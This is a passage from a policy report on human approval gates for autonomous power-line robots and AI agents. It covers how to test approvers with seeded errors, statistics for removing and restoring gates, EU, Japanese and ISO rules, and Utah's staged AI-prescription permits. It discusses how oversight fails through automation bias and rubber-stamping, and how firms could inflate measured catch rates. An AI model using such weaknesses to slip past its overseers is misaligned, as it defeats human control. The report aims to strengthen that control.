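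Collecting the results of 40 tests takes about 37 working days if a robot makes four three-phase connections a day. With three gates per wire, it sends 36 requests a day, and adding 3% as many seeded errors gives the operator about one test a day. Each test directly costs only about $2 in the earlier example, but adding more would also take up the operator's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of approval requests from software agents, found that safety was highest when people reviewed only some of the actions.

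Testing also changes the catch rate it measures. If one critical step in 500 is wrong, a 3% test rate makes planted errors 15 times as common as real ones. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Regular tests may therefore help operators catch real errors, which is one reason airports use them. But the measured 75% catch rate may hold only while the tests continue, so a utility that stops testing after two months shouldn't keep relying on it.

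The utility must count false rejections too. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the refused steps and judge which were correct.

### When a score is fair to one person

Comparing individual operators takes far more tests than measuring a team. Psychologists use "reliability" to mean the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance. Buser and colleagues cite a minimum reliability of 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 for decisions with consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining.

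At the airport, it took about 100 tests per screener to reach 0.7. If a test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

With 40 tests instead of 100, $k = 0.4$ and the reliability falls to about 0.48, so chance would account for more than half of the differences between operators. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 386 tests, which is more than a year of testing at one a day. These figures come from baggage screening and may differ for robots, but a small crew will probably never have enough data to rank its members fairly.

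The number of tests needed also grew as the airport's screeners improved. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 tests, because most screeners scored near the top and their scores differed little. They may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Attaching consequences to test scores can also distort behaviour. An operator who fears failing to spot a test may refuse anything unusual, and enough false rejections can cancel the gate's benefit. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose similar tests for people who approve AI agents' actions in banks, and call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

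### Why no routine signal is enough

A high approval rate is consistent with both a good robot and an inattentive approver. Suppose that a robot sends 1,000 requests and two are wrong:

| Approver | Wrong steps refused | Correct steps refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 2% of requests at random | Probably none | About 20 | 98% |

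The approver who refuses at random has the lowest approval rate and could look like the most careful of the three.

Other signals in the approval log are ambiguous as well:

| Signal | Why it may look reassuring | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Long time to decide | The operator is checking | A queue, a distraction or a blurred picture |
| Many refusals | The operator is critical | A worse robot or needless caution |
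| Many edits | The operator engages with the proposal | A habit of making small changes |
| Frequent requests for another view | The operator looks for evidence | A first picture that shows too little |

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such signals are to interpret. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. This looks like declining attention, especially as approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, but the agents' code may also have improved. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether those updates made the code better.

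However, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could suggest more careful checking. Yu and colleagues think the code mostly spent longer in the queue. A robot's log should therefore record the time a request waits in the queue separately from the time it is on the operator's screen.

Combinations of signals are more useful. If an operator spends as little time on a tangle of similar wires as on a single clear one, the utility has good reason to run more seeded tests. Hsu and colleagues would reclassify a system whose logs consistently show reflexive approval as one that works alone and calls for help. An engineer should give almost no safety credit to a gate whose operators approve everything.

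### How many clean steps justify removing a gate

A utility can remove a gate when the robot makes so few errors that the pause costs more than it saves. If the robot's true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ steps in a row without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives this a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

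To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the robot must complete about 3,000 steps (250 twelve-step jobs) without an error. If it makes one error, it needs about 4,750 steps, and if it makes two, it needs about 6,300.

But those 250 jobs involved stripping only 250 wires. For that step alone, the upper bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. A utility that wants to remove the gate before stripping needs 3,000 clean strips, and successful tool changes don't count toward that total. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, so thirty strips on one sunny afternoon with the same camera settings are weaker evidence than thirty spread over many sites.

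A rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't low enough for every step. In the earlier example, a pause costs $2 and a critical mistake costs $50,000. If the approver catches 75% of errors and never refuses a correct step, the gate stops being worth its cost only when the error rate falls below

$$p = \frac{2}{0.75 \times 50{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{18{,}750}$$

Showing that would take about 56,000 clean steps. A fleet of 20 robots, each doing twelve strips a day, would need 234 working days. With an approver who catches only 17% of mistakes, about 13,000 steps would be enough, because the gate saves less. A limit of 1 in 1,000 suits a step where a mistake costs about $2,700. For a step that could kill someone, the utility should remove the gate only once a stronger protection has replaced it.

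### Count the steps that people refused

A gate that works hides the robot's errors. Suppose the robot carries out 3,000 steps without harm while operators correctly refuse six others. The clean record is the result of the robot and its operators working together. The robot alone was wrong in six of 3,006 proposals, or about 1 in 500, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 250. If the utility removes the gate because of the 3,000 clean steps, it should expect about six wrong steps in the next 3,000.

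The catch rate can also show that the robot's record looks better than it is. If operators catch 75% of errors and have refused six faulty steps, the robot probably proposed about eight, and two went through. Those two may have done no harm, or the harm may not have appeared yet, since a badly tightened joint can fail months later. The utility should inspect a sample of finished joints before it counts them as free of errors. It must also leave seeded errors out of the robot's record.

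### When the record no longer applies

A software update can change how the robot finds wires or chooses a spot, which may cause new errors. A new site may have different clamps or more crowded poles. Winter brings ice, low sun and stiff insulation. If only 300 of the 3,000 clean steps were on wet wires, the upper bound on the error rate for wet wires is 1%.

Hsu and colleagues propose that each record of an agent's reliability list in advance which changes void it and which require only a partial retest. In their example of a payments agent, a new version of the underlying model suspends the record until the agent passes new tests. Their sample records also expire after a month even if nothing changes.

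For a power-line robot, this could make gates almost permanent. One robot that strips twelve wires a day needs 250 working days to collect 3,000 clean strips, and monthly software updates from the supplier would reset the count long before then. Twenty robots could do it in about 13 days, but only if they have the same software and tools and work in similar conditions.

A partial retest can save some of that work. Engineers can run the new software on recorded scenes and compare its proposals with the old version's. If both versions choose the same wire and spot in every scene, the engineers may need fewer new field trials for that choice. Recorded scenes can't show how the arm behaves when it touches the wire, so a change to the controller needs physical tests.

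### Rules for restoring a gate

The utility should write these rules before it removes a gate, because after an incident there will be pressure to call the error a rare exception.

| What happens | What to restore | When the gate can go again |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful error or a near miss | The gate before that step, on every robot with the same software | After engineers fix the cause and the robot builds a new clean record |
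| A software update | Gates before every step the update could affect | After a retest that matches the change |
| A new site, tool or type of wire | Gates before the steps that depend on it | After enough clean steps in the new conditions |
| Weather or a season outside the record | Gates while those conditions last | After a separate record for those conditions |
| A failed sensor or interlock | Gates before the steps it protected, or a halt if a person can't replace it | After engineers repair and test it |
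| An expired record | Every gate that the record justified removing | After a fresh check of recent work |

If engineers change the software after an error, the count restarts from zero. Otherwise, the error stays in the count, even if they think it was bad luck.

Any operator should be able to restore a gate immediately. Removing one should require a named engineer who doesn't benefit from faster jobs. This is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' advice to separate oversight from the rewards of approval.

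When a utility restores the gate, an operator who hasn't reviewed a clamp position for a year may catch fewer errors than in the old tests. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice, and a utility could keep the gate on a random tenth of jobs for the same reason. When it restores the gate on all jobs, it should measure the catch rate again.

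## What laws and standards already require

Neither the European Union's general rules on AI and machinery nor Japan's guidelines for businesses require a person to approve every step of a robot's job. The EU rules mostly require that people can supervise a machine and stop it. The Japanese guidelines are voluntary and call for a way to bring human judgment into what a robot does. The Chinese document on 400-volt robots is still a draft, but it comes closer to requiring approval because a person helps to confirm the work.

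Such rules can ask for four different things:

- **Approval before action:** the machine has an approval gate.
- **Ability to intervene:** a person can stop, correct or override the machine, which otherwise carries on.
- **Supervision:** a person receives information and alerts about the machine's work.
- **Presence:** a person has to be at the machine or its controls.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

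The AI Act binds companies directly in every EU country. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026), the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
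- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires the system to wait for approval. A power-line robot could carry out all twelve steps of the lead connection without approval, as long as a trained operator could follow the work, overrule the robot and stop it safely. Step approval would let the operator reject a proposed step, but the robot would still need a stop control for problems that appear after approval.

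Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. That supports requiring a person's approval before the robot strips a wire, but not before it changes a tool. The article has no scale of risks, however, so the designer still has to decide which steps need approval.

The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of wrong steps that they must catch. A company could argue that it has met every item on the list even if its approver misses 95% of wrong steps, which is hardly effective oversight. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since the pilots who distrusted their automated systems also missed conflicts.

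### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14 requires human approval before an action in only one case, remote biometric identification, where software recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a security robot at a substation matches a visitor's face to a list of banned people. The robot can continue its patrol, but the utility may not have it block the visitor's way until two people have confirmed the match. This requirement applies only to that type of decision, not to the other steps the robot takes alone.

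The two people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system, according to a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The article doesn't require them to use different evidence, so the same blurred picture could mislead both.

The requirement for two people doesn't cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

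### Why Article 14 won't apply directly to most robots

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on weren't ready. It also changed how they reach machinery:

| Why the AI system is high-risk | Original date | Current date | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
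| It has a use that the AI Act lists, such as remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| It falls under certain other product laws, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| It falls under machinery law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | No, equivalent rules will become part of machinery law |

The European Commission must write the equivalent machinery rules, which have to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. A robot maker therefore can't yet know exactly what human oversight its product will need in August 2028. Designing for Article 14 of the AI Act now is a sensible precaution, since the new rules must provide a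 consistent level of protection.

It isn't always obvious whether a robot's software is high-risk. Software can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component, which the July regulation defines as a part that prevents or reduces risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. A collision check clearly fits. Software that chooses a wire is harder to classify. It is meant to automate work, and according to the regulation's introduction, systems intended only for automation don't perform a safety function. But if it chooses the wrong wire, that failure could endanger a worker.

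A utility should also check the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity. If the robot's AI is such a component, Article 14 could apply directly from December 2027. It is less likely to apply to a robot that only connects customers than to one that protects the grid itself.

Existing products get more time. A company that sells the first unit of a face recognition system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A buyer who wants the two-person check before then can require it in the contract.

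In aviation, the July regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain rules about AI safety components. This duty doesn't by itself require anyone to approve what an aircraft does.

### Starting a machine under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation matters more for most robots in the field. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). Robots that go on sale before that date still fall under the directive.

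Under the text published by the European Union (2026), a person must normally operate a control deliberately to start a machine, restart it after a stop or significantly change its operating conditions. This resembles an approval gate, but a machine in automatic mode may do these things on its own if that doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.

Once an operator has started the lead connection, the robot could therefore continue from step to step without asking, if the manufacturer can show that this is safe. A manufacturer that can't show this for placing the clamp might add a gate there. The gate alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the regulation also requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer could hardly call a mistaken approval unforeseeable, since 86% of the testers in Anthropic's trial failed to refuse a clearly dangerous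 command.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to first remove hazards or minimise them by design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. Having a person approve each step therefore can't replace insulation or a collision check that the manufacturer could have built in.

### The supervisor of an autonomous machine

The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which carries out its essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. A rover that inspects a substation would qualify. It is less clear whether the power-line robot would, because a person drives the truck and only the arms work autonomously.

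Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give a few orders. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must give them a complete and accurate view of its operation and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need a response. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

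This requires supervision and the ability to intervene. If the substation rover's supervisor steps away, the rover may continue its round as long as the function stays active. If the rover had approval gates, it would stop at the next one and wait.

The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor can give these orders only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working.

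A simple approval gate seems to fit within these limits, since the robot stops and then starts again when the supervisor approves. It is less clear that correcting the plan does, because telling the rover to inspect a different transformer, for example, doesn't stop it, start it or move it to safety. To steer the robot after a refusal, a person would have to switch to remote control, which has its own rules. For example, a remotely controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time, as the arm of Xie and colleagues' robot does.

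The control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered the action. If the rover detects a person in its path, it must not keep driving just because the supervisor approved the move.

### When the connection drops

The regulation requires that autonomous mobile machinery be unable to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. This could conflict with its requirement that a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. In the earlier clamp example, the radio link dropped while the clamp was still loose on a live wire, and the robot finished tightening it. If that robot counts as autonomous mobile machinery and losing the link makes its supervisory function inactive, the first requirement would make it stop and leave the clamp loose on the wire.

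The manufacturer could argue that the last few turns bring the robot to a safe state and don't count as continuing its work. The text doesn't settle this. Until the Commission or a technical standard does, the manufacturer should explain its choice in the risk assessment and keep the time between placing and tightening the clamp as short as possible.

### What the regulation means for the approval screen

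Several general requirements affect an approval gate even though they don't require one. If one control can trigger different actions, the action it will trigger must be "clearly displayed and subject to confirmation, where necessary". This rule would probably cover an "Approve" button that moves the arm at one step and cuts insulation at another, so a screen that shows only "execute step 5" might not be enough.

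The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, which includes avoiding a pace of work set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. A robot that requests approval every 20 seconds sets the operator's pace, and one that lets the operator veto every step requires them to watch continuously. Neither design is automatically illegal, but a manufacturer would need a good reason to use either for the whole job.

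Some requirements apply to machines whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving" and which can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, these machines must communicate to operators what they are going to do and why, but they may then proceed without the operator's reply or approval.

The regulation also requires these machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. It does not require a person to approve each step before the machine takes it.

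The required records include only part of what an investigator would need. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep data on the safety decisions that software-based safety systems make for a year, and a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. These requirements don't cover the picture that the approver saw, so a utility has to arrange to save it.

Finally, if a mobile machine could touch a live overhead line, its manufacturer must design it to prevent contact and electric arcs. If that risk can't be fully avoided, the design must still prevent any electrical hazard. A live-line robot touches the wire on purpose, so its manufacturer has to prevent those hazards through measures such as insulation, even if an operator approves the contact.

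### When a person must be present or hold a switch

The Machinery Regulation requires a person to be present for some machines that people drive. A self-propelled machine with a ride-on driver may travel only while the driver is at the controls, and a machine that a person walks beside may move only while that person keeps a control pressed. The regulation sets no such requirement for an autonomous rover, whose supervisor can be in another city.

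A similar rule applies when a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device switched off, such as during adjustment. Its dangerous functions may then work only while a person holds a control, and only in reduced-risk conditions. If the manufacturer can't meet all the conditions for this mode, it must provide other protection.

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, specifies a three-position enabling switch for technicians who teach a robot movements from inside the area that guards normally close off. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they let go or squeeze harder, as someone might in a panic. In automatic mode, nobody has to hold the switch.

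The technician consents to movement for as long as they hold the switch, but like other hold-to-run switches, it doesn't require them to approve any particular step. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It is written for industrial robots, so the maker of a power-line robot would have to check whether the standard covers its product.

### Japan's guidelines for agents and physical AI

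Japan's government published version 1.2 of its *AI Guidelines for Business* on 31 March 2026 (Kitahama Partners, *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*, 2026). The guidelines cover AI agents and "physical AI", meaning systems that sense their surroundings, decide for themselves how to reach a set goal and act in the physical world. An autonomous power-line robot is a physical AI system under this definition.

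Japan's communications and industry ministries described changes to their AI guidelines for businesses in *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), shortly before publishing them. Under the changes, businesses that supply agents or physical AI should build in a mechanism for human judgment, because these systems act autonomously. Businesses that use AI should rely on such a mechanism when the output could cause serious effects or harm. Those that use agents or physical AI should also regularly check the record of what the system did.

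The robot's supplier would therefore build the mechanism, and the utility would use it for dangerous steps. Requiring a person's approval before the robot strips the wire would fit this advice well. Letting a person veto the step, or having the robot ask when it is unsure, might also count, since the ministries' description doesn't specify when the person must decide or what happens if nobody answers.

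The ministries' overview of the final guidelines, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), bases the extent of any safeguard on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The appendix, *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), warns that excessive safeguards add costs and can cancel the benefits of AI. It also says businesses don't have to follow everything in it as written.

The ministries' description of the changes connects human judgment with serious harm, but it includes no risk levels that a utility could use to choose between step approval and a veto for a given task. The utility would still have to work that out, for example with the five questions and the break-even test.

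The overview also advises businesses to consider involving a person at suitable moments instead of letting AI decide alone. That advice appears under fairness and is meant to prevent biased results, so it offers little basis for a rule about when a robot may move its arm.

In the Japanese documents, the description of the changes also warns developers that the reasons a language model gives are plausible text and don't explain how it reached its decision. An approval screen should therefore not present those reasons as evidence. The appendix adds that people may be unable to keep up when AI systems interact at high speed, and suggests studying ways for the systems to monitor one another.

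The guidelines are voluntary, and Japan's AI law doesn't make them binding. Only one of the law's 28 articles really addresses companies, and the law contains no penalties, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). The law firm still advises companies not to ignore the guidelines, because they set expectations for good practice. Version 1.2 was still the latest in August 2026, but the government has committed to reviewing the wider system continually, so a company should check for a newer version before relying on this one.

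### Requirements as of December 2026

None of these laws and standards requires approval of each step. The AI Act's rule on identifying people is the only one that clearly requires approval before a decision. Most of the others require supervision or the ability to intervene.

| Instrument | Legal force | Date of application | What it demands of people | Approval of each step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
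| AI Act, Article 14, general rules | Binding | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for some products | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 14, remote biometric identification | Binding, with exceptions | 2 December 2027 | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | No, but approval before this type of decision |
| AI rules to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Binding once they apply | 2 August 2028 at the latest | Human oversight that reflects the AI Act | Details still to come |
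| Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machinery | Binding | 20 January 2027 | Supervision, with the ability to stop, start or move the machine to safety | No |
| Machinery Regulation, ride-on machines | Binding | 20 January 2027 | Presence of the driver at the controls during travel | No |
| Machinery Regulation, work with a guard removed | Binding | 20 January 2027 | A person holds a control while dangerous parts move, or other protection applies | No |
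| ISO 10218:2025, enabling switch | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Published in 2025 | A person holds the switch during certain manual work | No |
| Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, version 1.2 | Voluntary | Published on 31 March 2026 | A mechanism for human judgment, especially where serious harm is possible | No |

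## How a regulator could say when step approval is required

A regulator that wants to require a live-line robot to stop for approval has little existing regulation to copy. It could list the actions that always need approval, set a risk level above which any action needs approval, require proof that few errors get through, or issue a permit whose conditions loosen as evidence builds up. These options differ in how easily an inspector can check them, how a firm could comply on paper without making anything safer, and how much they cost a contractor with one robot.

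### A list of actions

The simplest rule lists the actions that need approval. For example, it could ban a robot from cutting or stripping the insulation of a live wire until a qualified person approves. An inspector can check compliance in a morning by watching the robot make a connection, withholding approval at each listed action and seeing whether the arm stays still. The log should also show whether the robot has ever acted without an answer to a request for approval.

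A firm could meet the rule's wording but not its purpose by adding an "OK" button beside a green marker. It could also merge stripping into a larger step called "prepare the wire", so that the operator approves the cut before the robot has chosen where to make it. The rule therefore has to limit what one approval can cover.

Lists also go out of date. Some clamps have teeth that pierce the insulation, so a robot using them wouldn't strip the wire and wouldn't need approval under this rule, even though it makes a permanent hole. Utah avoided this problem in a permit for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, by listing what the AI may do rather than what needs approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the AI renew only the medicines on an attached list, so any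 medicine left off, even by oversight, stays with a physician.

A regulator could list the tasks that require step approval. A small contractor could follow the list without hiring a statistician, but the list would also slow down reliable robots. If it included wire stripping, a robot that had stripped 100,000 wires correctly would still have to wait for a person's approval before stripping the next one.

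### A risk threshold

A regulator could instead require approval when a step's average loss, the chance of an error multiplied by its cost, exceeds a limit such as $20. In the earlier cost example, the robot strips a wire wrongly once in 500 times and each mistake costs $50,000. The average loss is $100, so stripping needs approval. A minor step that goes wrong once in 100 times and costs $20 to fix has an average loss of 20 cents, so it doesn't need approval.

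The inspector now has to check the firm's estimates as well as the robot. A firm that wants to avoid step approval could claim that its robot strips wrongly only once in 5,000 times, which would cut the average loss to $10. An inspector who saw a few hundred jobs without a mistake couldn't disprove that claim.

The regulator can close this gap by making the firm use the highest error rate consistent with its record. By the 3/n rule, 250 clean strips are consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%, which means an average loss of up to $600. The firm would need about 7,500 clean strips to bring that loss below $20. A new robot would then start with gates, and the regulator would not have to guess how good it is.

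A dollar limit works poorly for deaths, so the regulator would probably also require approval for any step that could kill someone, however unlikely the error. The rule needs an exception for steps that are unsafe to interrupt, such as placing and tightening a clamp.

A risk threshold lets useful robots work without unnecessary pauses. It is harder on small operators, who may have to pay for a risk assessment. The manufacturer could supply a standard assessment, and the operator could add local conditions such as crowded poles.

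### A required catch rate or overall error rate

A regulator could also set a result and let the firm decide how to reach it. A required catch rate measures only the approver. An overall error rate measures the wrong steps that the robot actually carries out. If the robot proposes a wrong step with probability $p$ and the approver catches a share $d$ of them, that rate is

$$p(1-d)$$

Suppose an older robot is wrong once in 500 steps and its approver catches 75% of the errors, so it carries out one wrong step in 2,000. A newer robot is wrong once in 5,000 steps and has no approver. A rule requiring a 75% catch rate would allow the older robot and ban the newer one, even though the newer one carries out fewer than half as many wrong steps. The rate of wrong steps carried out is therefore a better target than the catch rate. The catch rate is useful for checking an approver that the firm already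 relies on.

To check a catch rate, an inspector would review the results of the firm's tests with seeded errors and then plant a few more. To check an overall error rate, the inspector would open a random sample of finished joints and compare them with the work orders, because a log can record a bad joint as a success.

A firm could inflate its measured catch rate by planting obvious errors, testing its best operator or warning staff about test days. The regulator can make this harder by supplying the errors and choosing which shifts to test. It must also cap false rejections.

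Small operators would struggle most with this kind of rule, because showing an overall error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps without an error. A contractor whose only robot strips 12 wires a day would need ten years, while a utility with 20 such robots would need about six months. But this kind of rule gives engineers the most freedom, because a better camera or interlock counts for as much as a better approver.

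### Utah's permit for AI prescriptions

A staged permit requires a person to approve everything at first, then lifts that requirement as evidence arrives. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a company whose AI can issue first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can select only from preapproved topical treatments, does not cover severe acne, and has permission until 5 October 2027.

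*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) gives the company's version, in which two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage and the last stage uses a monthly sample of 10%. A physician also reviews every case with a side effect or an escalation to a person.

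To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The 95% target is a weak test with so few patients. Suppose each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, and the physicians would disagree with 8% of the AI's choices in the long run. The chance that they disagree with five or fewer, so that the AI passes anyway, is

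$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}\,0.08^{k}\,0.92^{100-k} \approx 0.18$$

Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. A system with exactly 96% agreement would fail the same test about one time in five.

Agreement, like an approval rate, is a poor measure of whether the physicians are checking. Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot. A firm that wanted only to appear compliant could use reviewers who have a stake in the result, or start with its easiest patients. An inspector should check who did the reviews and how the firm selected the cases, and should plant some wrong prescriptions to see whether the reviewers catch them.

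Doctronic's earlier permit shows how slowly a system can move through the stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. The office knew of no serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages. A regulator that leaves these measurements until later may keep a useful system under full approval without knowing how much benefit is lost to the delay.

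Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review under such permits becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In Doctronic's case, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) points out that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always request one. These safeguards help only if the AI, the patient or the pharmacist recognises the problem.

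### When nobody can recall the error

A physician who reviews an acne prescription two days later can still tell the patient to stop using the cream. A line worker who reviews a robot's cut two days later can't put the insulation back. Reviewing permanent steps afterwards gives the engineers evidence about the next wire, but it doesn't protect this one. A permit for the power-line robot would therefore need different stages:

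| Stage | Acne prescriptions in Utah | Live-line robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physicians approve every prescription | An operator approves every step |
| 2 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards | The robot does reversible steps alone, but still needs approval for permanent ones |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample | The gate before a permanent step ends only when the robot's record for that step is good enough, and workers inspect a sample of finished joints |

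The number of cases would also have to be much larger. If no serious harm occurs in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be tolerable for mild creams that rarely cause serious harm, but not for cutting live wires.

The count should also be separate for each type of step, as in the version of Doctronic's permit described in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In that version, a physician must check the first 250 renewals of each drug class, whereas the draft agreement refers to the first 250 patients.

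A robot can collect some of this evidence without risk. While operators still choose where to strip, the software can record the spot it would have chosen without showing it to them. Operators can't simply agree with a choice they haven't seen, so a match is stronger evidence than an approval.

Sampling in the last stage can miss bad joints. If 5 of 1,000 joints are bad and workers inspect 100 at random, they have about a 59% chance of missing all five. The permit should therefore require inspection of every joint after a complaint, a fault or an unusual torque reading.

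Large fleets would pass through the stages first. A regulator can help small operators by letting them share a record with others who use the same software on similar lines. The regulator should also involve the authority that knows the work, which for a power-line robot would be the electrical safety authority. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't grant such a permit without the agency that regulates the industry.

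### Arguments for compulsory approval

A regulator can hold a firm accountable without requiring a person to approve each dangerous step. Supporters of compulsory approval can argue that it gives somebody a duty to answer for each step and stops the firm from blaming "the algorithm". But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bans it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Those duties continue after physicians stop approving each prescription.

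Having a person approve each step may also help the public accept a robot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of Doctronic's agreement only afterwards, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that the board wanted the pilot closed. A rule that kept a person in charge might have caused less alarm. However, an employee who approves a robot's steps can't consent for the public. Unlike Nolla's patients, who agree to take part, people who live under a power line have no choice. A regulator that cares about consent should ask residents and line workers before it issues the permit.

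Local knowledge is a stronger reason for requiring step approval. A worker may remember that a storm crew swapped two leads last winter and that nobody updated the records, which no camera would reveal. This benefit disappears if the approver is in a distant control room and has never seen the pole, so the rule would have to specify who approves. In some cases, a local worker could instead correct the records before the job, and the robot could work without stopping for approval.

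People can also notice errors that an automatic check misses because its designers neither foresaw them nor trained it to recognise them, such as a child's kite string wrapped around the lead. The available evidence is discouraging, though. In Anthropic's trial, the testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check had let through. Even that is better than nothing if pausing causes little disruption and the error could kill someone, but it would not justify leaving out a better sensor.

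### Two arguments against it

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies wrongly assume people can reliably oversee algorithms. Most research suggests they can't, so requiring oversight creates a false sense of security. It also makes it easier for officials to adopt a flawed system and for its supplier to avoid responsibility.

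For example, a regulator might refuse to allow a robot that connects the wrong wire once in 100 times, but accept it if a person approves each connection. If that person catches 17% of errors, the robot would still connect the wrong wire about once in 120 times, so the regulator would have accepted nearly the same risk it had refused.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it. This would allow approval gates that someone has tested. A robot's movements may be easier to judge than the government algorithms Green mainly has in mind, but until researchers measure how often people who approve a robot's steps catch its mistakes, the burden of proof should stay on the firm that relies on those people.

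Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

An approval gate could easily have this effect. Suppose the screen shows a clear picture of the wrong wire, labelled as the right one, and the operator approves it after four seconds. The log records the operator's name and the time, but not that the manufacturer left the tag out of the picture or that the manager expected 40 connections that day.

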